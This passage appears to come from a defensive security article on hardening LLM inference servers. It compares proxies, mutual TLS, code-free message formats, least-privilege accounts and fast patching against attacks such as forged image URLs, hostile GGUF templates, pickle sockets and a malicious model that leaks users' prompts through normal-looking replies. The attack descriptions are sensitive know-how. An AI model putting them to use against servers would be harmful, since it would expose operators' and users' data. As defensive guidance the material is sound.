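A service mesh also protects less well against forged image links than TLS built into the application does. The mesh's proxy handles all of a server's outgoing traffic, so a forged request to another internal service carries the server's valid certificate. With built-in TLS, if the application uses its certificate only for connections it makes on its own behalf, the forged request arrives without one and the other service rejects it.

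Seven milliseconds would be far too much delay for the data that GPUs exchange while they generate text. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) tested two machines connected over TCP, the ordinary method, and over RDMA, which lets a network card move data straight into another machine's memory. It reports that a small exchange took 143 microseconds over TCP and 27 over RDMA. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters needs 64 exchanges per token, so TCP adds about 7.4 milliseconds more to each token than RDMA would, or 3.7 seconds to an answer of 500 tokens.

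The usual encryption methods, including TLS, run on the main processor and not on the network card or GPU, according to *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026). An operator who added TLS to traffic that uses RDMA would probably have to give up RDMA, which would slow the traffic in addition to any slowdown from the encryption itself.

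Encryption built into the hardware adds less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured encrypted links between four GPUs in one machine. Direct transfers lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, and small writes took about four times as long, a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models. The paper reports a 10% loss for the operation that combines the GPUs' partial results, but its own figures, 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it, imply a 16% loss.

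These measurements support PyTorch's speed argument for the bulk traffic between GPUs, though not for small control messages.

### Messages and files that can't carry code

If A and B exchanged JSON or msgpack, with no fallback to pickle, even an attacker who controlled A couldn't run code on B just by sending it a message, though they could still send false instructions. None of the network controls prevents this kind of code execution.

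A plain format doesn't have to be slow for large arrays. In an example from PyZMQ's documentation, the sender describes the array's shape and number type in a short JSON header and sends the numbers as raw bytes, without making an extra copy of them.

Avoiding pickle gives weaker protection for model files, because other formats can still contain something that the server executes. The blog infosecge describes CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in how SGLang handles the chat template in GGUF files. A chat template contains instructions for arranging a conversation in the form that a model expects. SGLang processed it with a template language that could run code, so a malicious GGUF file could take over the server.

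### Accounts and cloud credentials

Running the model server under an ordinary account instead of root limits what an attacker can change, but doesn't keep them out. The Probllama and Open WebUI attacks relied on writing to sensitive files, which an ordinary account often can't do.

The credential stealer tried to read the settings of every running process. On Linux, root can read them all, but an ordinary account can normally read only those of its own processes. Without root access, the program would have missed keys belonging to other software on the machine, but it would still have found the keys in LiteLLM's own settings, which were its first target.

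An intruder in the example could also read prompts and copy the weights, because the server needs access to both. Giving each service its own account helps keep an intruder in one service out of the others. Hammouchi and Lenzini used a single account for all their services, which simplified the outgoing rule but was safe only because the decoys held nothing of value.

Cloud credentials work in much the same way. If A's role can only read one storage folder of models, a thief who gets its credentials can copy those models but can't access the training data or start new machines. But somebody has to define a role for each server and update it when the server needs different access.

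### How fast is fast enough?

In April 2026, an attacker targeted Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy within 13 hours of the advisory's listing in GitHub's main database. Earlier that month, according to infosecge, Sysdig caught an attack on marimo, a Python notebook program, 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure. These are the first attempts anyone saw, and most servers probably had longer before they were attacked. But an operator can't know which servers attackers will try first, so a monthly update cycle is too slow for anything strangers can reach.

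Updating within hours is hard. Someone has to see the advisory, test the new version with the company's model and restart the server, which then has to load the weights again. Sysdig adds that companies often deploy model servers outside their normal security reviews, and that vulnerability scanners may not cover them until well after disclosure. Changing a proxy or firewall rule is usually quicker. In the LMDeploy case, an operator could have blocked image links the same evening and installed the update later in the week.

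Some flaws have no patch, such as the broadcast flaw that vLLM's developers declined to repair. Operators have to turn off the affected feature or isolate it. Patching also doesn't change intended behaviour, so the newest vLLM still answers /pause requests without a key.

### Controls against flaws

In the table, "stops" means a correctly configured control blocks the attack, and "limits" means it blocks some versions of the attack or reduces the damage.

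| Control | Open endpoint on the API port | Forged image URL | Hostile model file | Malicious upload | Internal pickle socket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with a list of paths | Stops | Leaves open, unless it removes links | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Isolated internal network | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Limits |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Leaves open | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
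| CURVE or mutual TLS between machines | Leaves open | Limits | Leaves open | Leaves open | Limits |
| Formats that can't carry code | Leaves open | Leaves open | Limits | Limits | Stops code from running |
| No root, narrow cloud credentials | Leaves open | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Fast patching | Leaves open if the behaviour is intended | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Whether a proxy stops an attack through model files, uploads or pickle sockets depends on where the attack starts. It can block a stranger's call to Ollama's pull function or to LMDeploy's function for linking engines, but it cannot control which repository an engineer chooses.

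The attack through that repository is the hardest of the four in the example to stop. Even if the company adds every control in the table, the engineer may still approve the hostile model. Its code then runs on A under the server's account and can read users' prompts and put them into ordinary-looking replies to the attacker's chat requests. This requires no improperly exposed port or unusual outbound connection. The company's best chance is to catch the problem before the model loads, by turning off repository code, pinning each model to an exact version and having someone check any model that needs its own code to load.
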